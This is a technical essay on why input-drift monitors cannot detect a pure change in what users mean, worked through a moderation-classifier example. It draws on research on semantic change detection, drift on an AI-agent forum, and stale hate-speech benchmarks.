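Many monitors examine the model's behaviour instead of the text. They may record how confident the model is, how often it gives each answer, or how often several models disagree. These measures are also calculated from x. If f(x) is the model's confidence in its answer to x, the average of f over a window is another rule T, and the proof applies to it unchanged. The moderation classifier gives the same message the same label with the same confidence whether the sender is friendly or hostile, and it flags the same share of all messages before and after the shift.

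In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) propose counting the inputs near the boundary between a classifier's two labels, where it is least certain. They write that this can "vicariously" track changes in P(y|x) without labels. On ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, their method performed about as well as one with full access to labels. But the count is a function of x, so it can change only when the inputs change. The results therefore show that the inputs changed in those datasets, but they are not evidence about cases where P(y|x) changes and the inputs don't.

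Another method trains a second model, the "student", to imitate the first, and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested a program of this kind in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*. The student's errors are measured against the first model's answers, which may themselves be wrong, so this method also compares two functions of x.

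Disagreement among models cannot detect a pure intent shift either. If the models are fixed and the input distribution has not changed, they disagree exactly as often as before, which is why Sanderink includes disagreement between fixed predictors in the theorem. Solozobov proves that no function of the inputs can detect a pure concept shift, yet recommends disagreement between models as the most promising signal when an adversary keeps the inputs looking normal. Disagreement could help if the adversary changes the inputs in ways that a cruder monitor would miss.

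A language model that rates each message for hostility is also a fixed function of x until its maker updates it. A newer version might have learned the hostile sense of w from its training data and rate the same messages as more hostile. The platform would then have evidence of the shift, but it would come from the new model's training data, since the incoming messages haven't changed.

### When the inputs change a little

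Real inputs are never perfectly stable. Sanderink gives a limit on how much a small change in them can reveal, in terms of *total variation*, δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Let P₀ be the distribution of windows before the shift and P₁ the distribution after it, and suppose that a detector raises an alarm for the windows in a set B. It is right after the shift with probability P₁(B) and right before it, by staying silent, with probability 1 − P₀(B). The average of the two is its balanced accuracy:

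½ · [P₁(B) + 1 − P₀(B)] = ½ · [1 + P₁(B) − P₀(B)] ≤ ½ · (1 + δ)

The inequality holds because P₁(B) − P₀(B) is at most δ. If δ is 0, the best possible detector does no better than a coin toss. Sanderink applies this limit, which was already familiar from work on data streams, to scores that predict a model's errors.

When the insults are added to the friendly uses, δ for a single message is 0.109, so no detector can exceed 55% balanced accuracy on one message. With 1,000 messages, δ is close to 1 and detection is easy. After a pure intent shift, δ is 0 for a window of any size, so waiting for more messages does not help. Sanderink notes that the same limit applies to monitors that add up evidence day after day, if δ is defined over the whole sequence of inputs.

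Sanderink also checked the limit on images, averaging a model's predicted errors over 10,000 pictures at a time. When the pictures were visibly corrupted, this average separated the conditions with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a bad case gets a higher score than a good one, so 0.5 is chance. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as the limit requires.

In a simulation on up to 100 American shares, similar averages scored only about 0.55 at identifying bad days for a model that ranked the shares. An index based on how well the model's earlier rankings turned out scored 0.72. Stock market inputs do change, so this is weaker evidence for the theorem, but it illustrates the advantage of waiting for outcomes.

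### What the platform cannot rule out

The operator of the moderation platform sees a PSI of zero, stable confidence, and the usual share of flagged messages. Let a be the share of messages with w that the classifier now labels correctly. If we assume that the other 90% of messages are unaffected, its accuracy on all traffic is

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × a = 0.828 + 0.10 × a

The monitors provide no information about a, which could be anything from 0 (every use is an insult) to 1 (every use is friendly), so accuracy could be anywhere from 82.8% to 92.8%. That range includes both the original 92.3% and the true figure of 86.8%.

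Even this range is optimistic, because the monitors cannot justify the assumption about the other 90% either. Without that assumption, accuracy could have any value. If the operator has reason to believe that no more than 60% of the uses of w are hostile, the range narrows to between 86.8% and 92.8%, but this improvement also comes from outside knowledge rather than the data.

### What the experiments add

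Solozobov tested the limit on 1,370,742 loans that the American online lender Lending Club issued between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default, then ran four monitors on each later year. The monitors measured changes in the borrowers' data, in the model's scores, and in two indicators of its confidence. To imitate a pure concept shift, he left the borrowers' data unchanged and swapped defaults and repayments in the records of some loans. He reversed 3% of the outcomes for 2009 and gradually increased the share to 25% for 2013 and later years.

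Reversing a quarter of the outcomes did not change any monitor's reading in any year. In 2013, for example, the PSI for the borrowers' data was 1.890 with or without the reversals. In another test, Solozobov added random noise to the borrowers' data, and the readings were again identical with and without reversed outcomes.

These results hold by construction. The software calculates its readings from the borrowers' data and the model's predictions, and reversing an outcome changes neither. The experiment could therefore have failed only if a programming error had leaked the outcomes into the monitors, which is why Solozobov calls it a "structural verification". It is a useful test of his software, but using as many as 1.37 million loans does not strengthen the evidence for the theorem.

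Lukats and colleagues studied changes that input monitors can detect in principle. They state that these monitors miss a change in P(y|x) unless P(x) changes too. They ran seven monitors on eleven streams of real data, including insect recordings, weather data and electricity prices. Only one stream had known moments of change with stable periods in between, which are necessary for counting both missed changes and false alarms.

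On this stream, which contained five changes, the program D3 got the best overall score. It trains a classifier to tell old data from new, and raises an alarm when the classifier does this too well. In its best configuration, it went more than 20,000 data points between false alarms but missed three changes. Another program, BNDM, found all five but raised a false alarm about every 5,000 points. So input monitors can perform poorly even when there is a change to detect.

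For the other ten streams, the researchers had to judge the programs indirectly, by how well a classifier performed when restarted after every alarm. They acknowledge that this measure is doubtful. Earlier work had shown that restarting a classifier at regular intervals can beat sophisticated detection, and in their tests more frequent alarms generally improved accuracy up to a point. Better accuracy after an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the alarm was justified.

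### What a model's errors reveal

With labels, one can monitor a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The proof does not apply to the loss, which depends on y as well as x. A pure intent shift that makes the old answers wrong more often will raise the loss.

However, the loss of a fixed model can change while the best possible model stays the same, or stay the same while the best possible model changes. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show this in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, which studies the common practice of testing a model on each new labelled example before training on it.

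Both can occur on the moderation platform. The first happens if insults rise only to 40% of the messages with w, because "harmless" is then still the best label. For the reverse case, suppose a second word is as common as w, and the classifier labels messages with either word "harmless". Insults rise from 5% to 52% of the messages with w and fall from 48% to 1% of those with the other word. The total number of errors stays the same, so the loss is unchanged, but the best label for messages with w is now "insult".

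Hinder and colleagues also prove when the two kinds of change coincide. They do so for problems with two labels when the models output probabilities and are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, and the loss is the squared error. Under these conditions, whenever P(y|x) changes, no single model is close to optimal in both periods. This explains the first case above, where a classifier that outputs only a label need not change, but one that reports a probability should raise it from 0.05 to 0.40.

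A survey on monitoring, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), concludes that loss is generally unsuitable for detecting drift when the aim is to monitor a system's surroundings rather than to decide when to update a model. It focuses on methods without labels, and points out that only changes in the inputs matter in that setting. That is reasonable for a sensor network, where the readings themselves are of interest. But a moderation platform that follows this advice will miss a pure intent shift, so it is better off with an imperfect measure of errors than with none.

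### When a shift also disturbs the inputs

Defenders of input monitoring can accept the proof but argue that pure shifts are rare, since a new intent usually brings other changes in what people write. According to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024), changes in the inputs and in P(y|x) commonly occur together, but either can occur without the other, and a severe change in one does not imply a severe change in the other.

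Monitoring the inputs is also cheaper than labelling them, because unlabelled text costs almost nothing. Sethi and Kantardzic calculate that labelling 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day, to check a hate speech detector, would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people. This example makes labelling look more expensive than it is, because the precision of an accuracy estimate depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the share of traffic they cover.

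Werner and colleagues provide some evidence that monitoring inputs can help. Their model predicted forest type from terrain features. Retraining it whenever a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a change in the inputs gave slightly higher accuracy than retraining it every 5,000 examples, with half as many labels. But they did not compare this with retraining equally often at random times, so the benefit may have come from the retraining and not from the alarms. They also note that they used only one dataset.

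A monitor that shows little change in the inputs is reassuring only if its user assumes that harm always comes with some minimum visible change. Suppose that any loss of accuracy L comes with an input change of at least c × L, where c is a known positive number. If the monitor shows a change of at most d, the loss is at most d/c. In the case with added insults, accuracy falls by 0.112 and the inputs change by 0.109 in total variation, so c is about 1. In the pure shift, c is 0, so the monitor gives no upper limit on the loss.

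One could try to estimate c from labeled past incidents. Tan and colleagues propose something similar for companies that used labels to detect drift in the past and want to stop paying for them. Their method judges new data using the records and verdicts of earlier checks. This can work if future shifts resemble past ones. If insults used to appear in addition to friendly uses but now replace them, an estimate based on those records will be wrong, and the new inputs will not reveal the error.

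Of the causes described earlier, news events probably fit the assumption best, and coded language fits it worst because its users have a reason to keep the inputs unchanged.

### Alarms over harmless change

An input monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose that during a football tournament, messages about football rise from 5% to 25% of the platform's traffic. Messages with w stay at 10%, and all others fall from 85% to 65%. With these three groups as bins, the PSI is

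0.20 × ln(25/5) + 0 + (−0.20) × ln(65/85) = 0.322 + 0.054 = 0.376

which is well above the usual threshold. If the classifier is as accurate on messages about football as on other messages without w, and people use w as they did at first, its overall accuracy is still 92.3%. The harmless change gives a reading of 0.376, while the harmful intent shift gives zero.

Significance tests have a further weakness on large platforms. With a million messages in each window, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and almost any two weeks will differ by more than that. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

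His own loan data have a similar problem. Even without any tampering, the PSI for the borrowers' data was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and all four monitors were past their thresholds from 2012 onwards. As he says, this was a stress test, since a real lender would not keep a model from 2008 for ten years. But once every alarm is on, the combined alarm score is at its maximum and cannot rise further if something gets worse.

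Whether a change in the inputs is harmless depends partly on the model. Hinder and colleagues point out that a statistic closely related to MMD can be large even when the model's decision boundary does not need to move. They also show that when only P(x) changes, some methods, such as decision trees, never need to discard old training data, while others, such as linear regression, may need to. A monitor that examines only the inputs cannot account for these differences between models.

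Sethi and Kantardzic developed their count of uncertain cases largely to avoid such false alarms, and it produced far fewer of them than methods that monitor all the features. However, it is not very sensitive to changes in inputs the classifier is confident about. On the moderation platform, these probably include the messages with w, because nearly all of them were harmless when the classifier was built. Even if w doubled in frequency, the count would hardly change. If 5% of the messages without w are uncertain cases and none of those with w are, an increase in messages with w from 10% to 20% of traffic would only lower the overall share of uncertain cases from 4.5% to 4.0%.

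## When a change of meaning shows in the surrounding text

A report of "no drift" means only that the chosen statistic has not changed. The proof in the previous section covers shifts that leave the whole distribution of messages unchanged. Many real shifts do change the text, but an operator can still miss them by measuring the wrong statistic.

Suppose that 20% of the friendly messages with w also contain the word "you", and 70% of the hostile ones do. As the mix of intents moves from 95:5 to 40:60, the share of messages with w that also contain "you" rises from 22.5% to 50%. Suppose also that "you" becomes rarer in other messages, so both words remain as common as before. The population stability index (PSI) then depends on what the monitor counts:

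| What the monitor counts | At first | Later | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with w, among all messages | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Messages with both w and "you", among all messages | 2.25% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Messages with "you", among those with w | 22.5% | 50% | 0.34 |

All three rows describe the same messages, but only the last one exceeds the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a pure intent shift, because the distribution of texts has changed, but an operator who watches word counts would still miss the change.

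How well the monitoring system that Gupta and colleagues describe detects a change also depends on its setup. Its sensitivity to a given change rose with the number of clusters into which it sorted the texts, then levelled off at between six and ten clusters. Results also varied with the program that turned the texts into vectors. BERT, for example, did well in some tests and badly in others.

### Where the change becomes visible

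We can order the cases by how far one has to look beyond a simple count:

| Where the change shows | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Insults with w come on top of the friendly uses | Counting w |
| Neighbouring words | w appears with "you" more often | Comparing the contexts of w |
| The wider conversation | The messages look the same, but angry replies follow | Reading whole threads |
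| Facts outside the text | Newcomers now send most of the messages with w | Account age, date or location |
| Nowhere in the records | The same people send the same messages and mean them differently | Fresh labels, that is, judgements made now of what the messages mean |

Cases further down the table require more data, which the platform may not keep or be allowed to use. For example, angry replies are part of the input only if the classifier reads the whole thread. Most research on changes of meaning deals with neighbouring words.

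### From neighbouring words to distances

The *distributional hypothesis*, which goes back to linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Researchers who study semantic change use it in reverse. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) explains that they infer a change of meaning from differences between a word's contexts in two periods, rather than observing it directly. This inference can fail in both directions, because people can use a word in its old sense to discuss new topics, and can give an old phrase a new meaning without changing the words around it.

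The older methods give each word one vector (a list of numbers) per period. *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system. It computes the vectors separately from each period's text, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. It then maps one period's vectors onto the other's and measures the *cosine distance* between a word's two vectors. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

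The mapping is necessary because each training run starts from random numbers. Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026), in *Dynamics of Meaning*, a study of Sinhala texts, explain that the resulting spaces are arbitrarily rotated relative to each other. One common remedy is *orthogonal Procrustes* alignment. It takes a set of anchor words that occur in both periods, puts their vectors into two tables, W₁ and W₂, and finds the rotation Q that makes

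‖W₂Q − W₁‖

as small as possible. The double bars stand for the overall distance between the tables.

In two dimensions, suppose that in the first period "bread" points to 0°, "water" to 90° and w to 10°. In the second, "bread" points to 30°, "water" to 120° and w to 100°. Without alignment, w seems to have turned by 90°, a cosine distance of 1. But the anchors, "bread" and "water", show that the whole space has turned by 30°. Rotating the second space back by 30° puts w at 70°, so w has moved by 60°, a cosine distance of 1 − cos 60° = 0.5.

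This works only if the anchors have kept their meanings. Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2020), in *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, found that using many anchors improved accuracy for languages with little change, but that the number of anchors had to be chosen more carefully for languages with more change.

Newer methods use a language model that gives every single occurrence of a word its own vector, based on the sentence around it. If the same model processes both periods, no alignment is necessary. There are then two standard ways to compare the periods, which Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, set out. *Prototype distance* is the cosine distance between the average vectors of the two periods. *Average pairwise distance* (APD) compares every use a from the first period, A, with every use b from the second, B:

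APD(A, B) = 1/(|A|·|B|) · Σ_a Σ_b δ(a, b)

where δ is the cosine distance and |A| and |B| are the numbers of uses.

Suppose the model gives every friendly use of w the vector (1, 0) and every hostile use the vector (0, 1). Then two uses of the same kind are at distance 0, and a friendly use and a hostile use are at distance 1.

- The average vectors are (0.95, 0.05) at first and (0.40, 0.60) later. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.41 / (0.951 × 0.721) = 0.60, so the prototype distance is 0.40.
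- A random early use and a random late use differ with probability 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59, so the APD is 0.59.

A word that has always been half friendly and half hostile has a prototype distance of 0, as it should, but an APD of 0.50, because half of all pairs differ. Ranking words by APD would put this unchanged word just behind w. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), a study of scientific terms, also applies maximum mean discrepancy to the uses of a single word, whereas monitoring software applies it to whole windows of inputs. This measure accounts for the variety of uses within each period. With cosine similarity, the squared discrepancy is 0.905 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.605 for w, and 0 for the unchanged word.

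### How accurate the methods are

Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) describe the first large shared test, a 2020 competition, in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*. It had 156 target words in English, German, Latin and Swedish, with texts from two periods for each language. The English texts came from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. For the three modern languages, annotators rated how closely pairs of uses were related in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and an algorithm then grouped the uses into senses. The test used about 100,000 judgements, which took 1,000 hours.

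Thirty-three teams had to identify which words had gained or lost a sense, and rank the words by how much the mix of their senses had changed. The organisers measured the change in mix with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no sense in common. An intent shift is a similar change, but in the mix of intents behind a word. If the mix for w goes from 95:5 to 40:60, the distance is 0.53.

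The yes-or-no question, however, would miss the change in w. In the modern languages, the organisers counted a sense as new if it appeared at most twice in the earlier sample of up to 100 uses and at least five times in the later one. The hostile sense of w already appears five times in the first hundred uses, so it would not count as new. The German data include a real case like this, *Eintagsfliege*, which means a mayfly or a passing fad. In the earlier sample, it had 12 uses in one sense and 45 in the other. In the later sample, the counts were 85 and 6. The word has a distance of 0.66 but is officially listed as having no change of senses.

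The system by Pražák and colleagues came first on the yes-or-no question of whether a word had changed meaning, with an average accuracy of 68.7%. Answering "no change" every time would have scored 57.6%. In English, the system was right about 23 of 37 words, only two more than that constant answer. It labelled a word as changed if its distance was above average, a rule that will flag some words even when no word has changed meaning.

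For the ranking, the best team reached an average rank correlation of 0.527, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is the expected score for a random order. Its scores ranged from 0.41 for Latin to 0.73 for German. The most successful systems all used one vector per word for each period, and methods with a vector for each use of a word did worse. Schlechtweg and colleagues suggested that people had yet to learn how to use these newer models, and that the competition's texts put the models at a disadvantage because the sentences were shuffled and the words reduced to their dictionary forms.

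Since then, vectors for individual uses have overtaken the older kind. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested several measures on datasets in seven languages, using XL-LEXEME, a model trained to judge whether a word means the same in two sentences. APD reached a rank correlation of 0.635. Their own measure, which pairs each early use with a similar late one, reached 0.694 after they compressed the vectors. That training matters a great deal, since general multilingual models scored only about 0.35 with APD. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2020, because the set of languages is different.

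One can also ask a chatbot whether two uses of a word have the same meaning. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a review, cites tests of ChatGPT by Periti and colleagues, who found this approach promising but less accurate than models like BERT, especially for fine distinctions over short periods. A moderation platform needs those distinctions because it has to detect changes over weeks or months.

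The standard test contains errors. Phan-Tat and colleagues found 212 scanning errors in the first 100 rows of the older Swedish texts. In the English data, a program had marked "landing" in "sail round an island without landing" as the noun "land", one of the target words. They also argue that the German *Seminar* shifted from meaning a university department to meaning a course, but the official answer is that it did not change, so a system that detected the shift would have lost a point.

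### What misleads them

The organisers of the 2020 test had paired changed words with unchanged ones of similar frequency, so that systems could not use frequency to tell them apart. Many systems nevertheless predicted more change for rare words and for words whose frequency had changed. For some, the correlation between predicted change and frequency exceeded 0.8. Some teams had designed their systems to rely partly on frequency. Gruppi and colleagues, for example, used the change in frequency as one of their signals. In an intent shift like that of w, the frequency stays constant, so a system with this bias will tend to underestimate the change in meaning.

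Rare words look unstable because of chance. Suppose that half of a word's uses are friendly and half are hostile in both periods, and that we sample ten uses from each. The number of friendly uses will differ between the samples by three or more about a quarter of the time. If it is seven in one and four in the other, the simple vectors from above give a prototype distance of 0.16, even though the word has not changed.

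Having less text can make these methods much less accurate. Jayatilleke and de Silva cite a study by Ehrenworth and Keith (2023), who cut the texts of the 2020 test down to about 150,000 words and found that the performance of three methods fell by 67% on average. Jayatilleke and de Silva had even less dated Sinhala text, with 64,813 words from 59 books. Only 210 distinct words occurred in all six of the centuries they compared.

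Changes of topic are harder to rule out than chance, because collecting more data does not remove them. Goworek and Dubossarsky point to work by Umarova and colleagues (2025), who applied such methods to whole vocabularies instead of selected words. Many of the highest-scoring words had kept their meaning but appeared in texts about different subjects. A platform that searched its entire vocabulary for new insults would face the same problem, so it should treat a high score as a reason to read some of the messages.

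### Whether such distances predict errors

Somebody running a classifier cares less about whether a word has changed than about whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. Chang and colleagues tested this with three measures of drift. Vocabulary drift depends on how rare a text's content words were in the training data. Structural drift depends on how unusual the text's sequences of parts of speech are (an adjective followed by a noun, for example). Their measure of semantic drift, much like APD, computes the average distance between each content word's vectors in the new text and its vectors in the training data.

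They trained language models to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each model, they learned how drift relates to errors from labelled texts like those it had trained on, and then predicted its accuracy on other kinds of text. The table shows the error in these predictions as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy does not change.

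| Drift measured | Reviews of other products | Reviews from later years | Sentence pairs from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 52% | 106% | 82% |
| Structural | 91% | 146% | 81% |
| Semantic | 58% | 110% | 79% |
| All three | 52% | 85% | 81% |

Using all three measures together was the most reliable, though vocabulary drift alone did just as well for new products. For later years, the case closest to our subject, each measure on its own did worse than assuming no change. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average over time, so there was also little to predict.

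The three measures were weak at identifying which texts a model would get wrong. Semantic drift was the best of them for reviews, with an AUROC of about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Distances between whole texts, computed from the trained classifier's vectors, did far better, with an AUROC of 0.82 or more for reviews. But these distances predicted accuracy poorly, and for later years their error was more than twice the error from assuming no change.

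None of these experiments tests an intent shift. Chang and colleagues measure changes in P(x) and leave changes in P(y|x) to future work. Their measure of semantic drift cannot distinguish the two senses of their own ambiguous sentence about the "sick" salamander, because the sentence by itself gives the same vectors in both.

### Drift on a forum of AI agents

In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the first eight weeks of MoltBook, a forum whose members are all AI agents, with Reddit and with PTT, a large Taiwanese message board. They trained word vectors on all the text from each platform, then trained them further on each week or month separately so that the vectors could be compared across periods. They measured drift as the cosine distance between a word's vectors in one period and the next, averaged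 over thousands of words. It was 0.2255 for MoltBook, 0.120 for Reddit and 0.1113 for PTT.

They checked five other explanations for the gap:

- **Language:** PTT is in Chinese and Reddit in English, yet their figures are similar.
- **Topic:** eight sections of Reddit, four of them on subjects that MoltBook also covers, scored between 0.055 and 0.100 individually. MoltBook's sections scored between 0.172 and 0.235.
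- **Length of the periods:** Reddit and MoltBook both had weekly periods.
- **Method:** APD with XL-LEXEME put the platforms in the same order, at 0.093, 0.081 and 0.045.
- **Type of model:** the families of models that they could compare differed little. However, they could identify the model for only 35% of the agents that had introduced themselves.

Word vectors therefore seem to drift more on MoltBook than on the two human forums, but this doesn't establish whether the agents changed what they meant. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the data in time, MoltBook still had a drift of 0.1007, against 0.0168 for PTT. They conclude that language on MoltBook is more variable whatever the order of the weeks. As a rough correction, we can subtract these values from the unshuffled drift, which leaves 0.125 for MoltBook and 0.095 for PTT and lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.3.

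Their two methods also barely agree on which words changed. Among the 500 words with the most drift, the rank correlation between the methods was about 0.10 for both MoltBook and Reddit. It was negative for PTT, though positive when function words and content words are considered separately. A high score for a particular word is therefore weak evidence that its meaning has changed.

A young forum can also show high drift simply because it is growing. r/vibecoding, a new section of Reddit for human programmers, scored 0.461 in its first eight weeks, twice MoltBook's score. Lin and colleagues attribute this to rapid growth, from 25 documents in the first week to 644 in the sixth, and do not treat the figure as comparable. But MoltBook was also new, so part of its drift may have the same cause. Chirper, an older platform for AI agents, scored 0.135, much closer to Reddit.

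One of their examples suggests how drift can arise without a change of meaning. The nearest neighbours of "moltspay", a term from payment software, changed from words such as "agentpay" and "agentwallet" to names of programming tools. The word may well have still referred to the same thing while the agents discussed it in a different context. The models behind the agents also do not learn from the forum, so a change of topic or of active agents is at least as plausible as a new shared meaning. Nobody has yet had people read the posts and judge what the words mean, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

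### When there is too little context

Distances between vectors can also be too small. In the example with w, a friendly and a hostile use were at distance 1, as if people always insulted each other in different words from those they used with friends. If the two kinds of use are at distance d instead, and uses of the same kind are still at distance 0, then

APD = 0.59 × d

If the contexts are nearly alike (d = 0.1), the APD is only 0.059, even though 60% of the uses are now insults. The earlier unchanged word, which has two clearly different senses, still has an APD of 0.50.

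For a one-word search query, such as "earthquake", d is exactly 0, because there are no other words to distinguish one use from another. The accuracy figures from the 2020 test are weak evidence about texts this short, because its organisers removed all English, German and Swedish sentences of fewer than ten words.

Users of coded language can deliberately keep d small. For example, the Chinese phrase for "fried chicken" fits in a restaurant review whether it means the food or "super".

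The wider conversation and facts outside the text can help in such cases. A search engine may have a record of which query came before "earthquake" and whether the user lives near the fault, and a platform may have a record of whether the recipient of a message blocked the sender. But if two long-standing members post "Nice one, w" in the same thread and only one means it as an insult, their messages and account data may be identical in everything the platform records, in which case the platform has to ask somebody what the messages mean.

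## Why the score on a fixed test set does not move

A platform that doubts its classifier will probably rerun its benchmark before it pays people to read messages. Suppose the test set contains n stored inputs, x_1 to x_n, with reference labels ℓ_1 to ℓ_n. The score of a model f is

S(f) = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = ℓ_i]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on the date. The inputs and labels stay as they were on the day of collection, and f changes only when somebody changes the model. Until then, a run today gives the same score as a run three years ago, apart from any randomness in the model's answers.

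The accuracy in use in period t is

A_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_t(f(x)|x)

For each text, this takes the probability that the model's answer is the right response now, and weights it by how common the text is now. If the makers drew the test set at random from the traffic of period 0 and labelled it correctly, S(f) is an estimate of A_0(f). After a pure intent shift, P(x) is the same as before, so the accuracy in use has moved away from that estimate by

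A_t(f) − A_0(f) = Σ_x P(x) · [P_t(f(x)|x) − P_0(f(x)|x)]

For the moderation classifier, this is the 5.5-point loss calculated earlier, so the 92.3% that the old test set still gives is 5.5 points too high.

### How a stale test set reverses a ranking

A second model labels every message containing w as an insult and otherwise gives the same answers as the first. On the old test set, 5% of the messages with w are labeled as insults, so the second model scores 0.828 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 83.3%. In current use, 60% of messages with w are insults, so its accuracy is 88.8%, the same as calculated earlier for a retrained classifier.

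| Insults among messages with w | First model in use | Second model in use | Lead of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 9.0 points |
| 40% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0 |
| 60% | 86.8% | 88.8% | −2.0 points |
| 90% | 83.8% | 91.8% | −8.0 points |

The first model leads by 9.0 points on the old test set in every row. Once more than half of the uses are insults, it is the worse model, but anyone who relies on the benchmark will still choose it.

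The same can happen with two versions of one classifier. If the platform's engineers retrain the first model on recent messages and get the second, accuracy in use rises by 2 points while the test score falls by 9. Many companies refuse to release an update that scores lower than the old version, and that rule would block this improvement.

The ranking does not always reverse, though. If every model misreads w in the same way, all their scores are too high by the same amount and their order is still correct. If intents have shifted only for texts that make up a share m of the traffic, one model's accuracy can change by at most m, and the difference between two models by at most 2m, so a lead of more than 2m cannot reverse. In the example, m is 0.10, so only a lead of more than 20 points would have been certain to hold.

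### Twenty models and six years of posts

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, examined whether benchmarks for hate speech mislead in this way. They tested 20 models, from small open ones such as FLAN-T5 and mT0 to GPT-4o and the moderation services of OpenAI and Google. Their first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, written between 2017 and 2022. The models had to call each post "respectful" or "toxic", and the researchers computed an F1 score for hateful posts and another for harmless ones in every year. Three of the models illustrate the results:

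| Model and type of post | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hateful | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, harmless | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Perspective API (Google), hateful | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Perspective API (Google), harmless | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mT0-large, hateful | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
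| mT0-large, harmless | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Averaged over all years and over hateful and harmless posts, GPT-4o scored highest at 0.71 and DeepSeek LLM-7b lowest at 0.37. Most models scored lower on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, and higher on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

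However, F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are. When they become rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags as hateful are harmless, even if its error rates on each kind of post stay the same. We can estimate how much rarer they became from the scores of FLAN-T5-small. Its F1 score for hateful posts is zero in every year, presumably because it labelled almost every post harmless. For such a model, the F1 score on harmless posts is 2p / (1 + p), where p is their share. Its scores were 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that about 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

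This change is enough to explain the results of mT0-large, the model that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the trend. Let h be the share of hateful posts, r the share of them that the model catches, and q the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. Then

F1 (hateful) = 2rh / (rh + q(1 − h) + h)

With r = 0.49 and q = 0.44 in both years, the formula gives 0.51 for 2017 and 0.38 for 2022, almost exactly the published scores. It also fits the scores on harmless posts. So mT0-large was apparently no better or worse at recognising hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017.

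GPT-4o did get slightly worse. Judging from its scores, it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless ones in 2022, up from about 30%. If it had been missing new insults, it should have caught a smaller share of the hateful posts in 2022.

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces one word with a newer expression and keeps the meaning. Some expressions are new words, such as "doomscrolling", and others are old words in a new sense, such as "ice" for a petrol or diesel vehicle. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not. Since the meaning does not change, a model should give both sentences the same label, but six of the 20 models changed the label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o changed it in 9.4% and Perspective API in 2.9%. Three models never changed a label because they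 gave every sentence the same one.

This is nearly the reverse of an intent shift, in which a word stays the same but its meaning changes. A model could treat all 341 pairs consistently and still misread every hostile use of w as friendly.

### Do old benchmarks predict the ranking?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four static benchmarks: HateCheck, Dynabench, HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus. They reported rank correlations between −0.31 and 0.19, and concluded that static benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time.

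Their own figures do not support this conclusion. All eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero, and most are wide. The one for HateCheck and the dated posts, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13. More seriously, the correlations do not follow from the F1 scores that the paper reports. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives strongly positive values:

| Benchmark | Dated posts, as published | Dated posts, from the scores | New words, as published | New words, from the scores |
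|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
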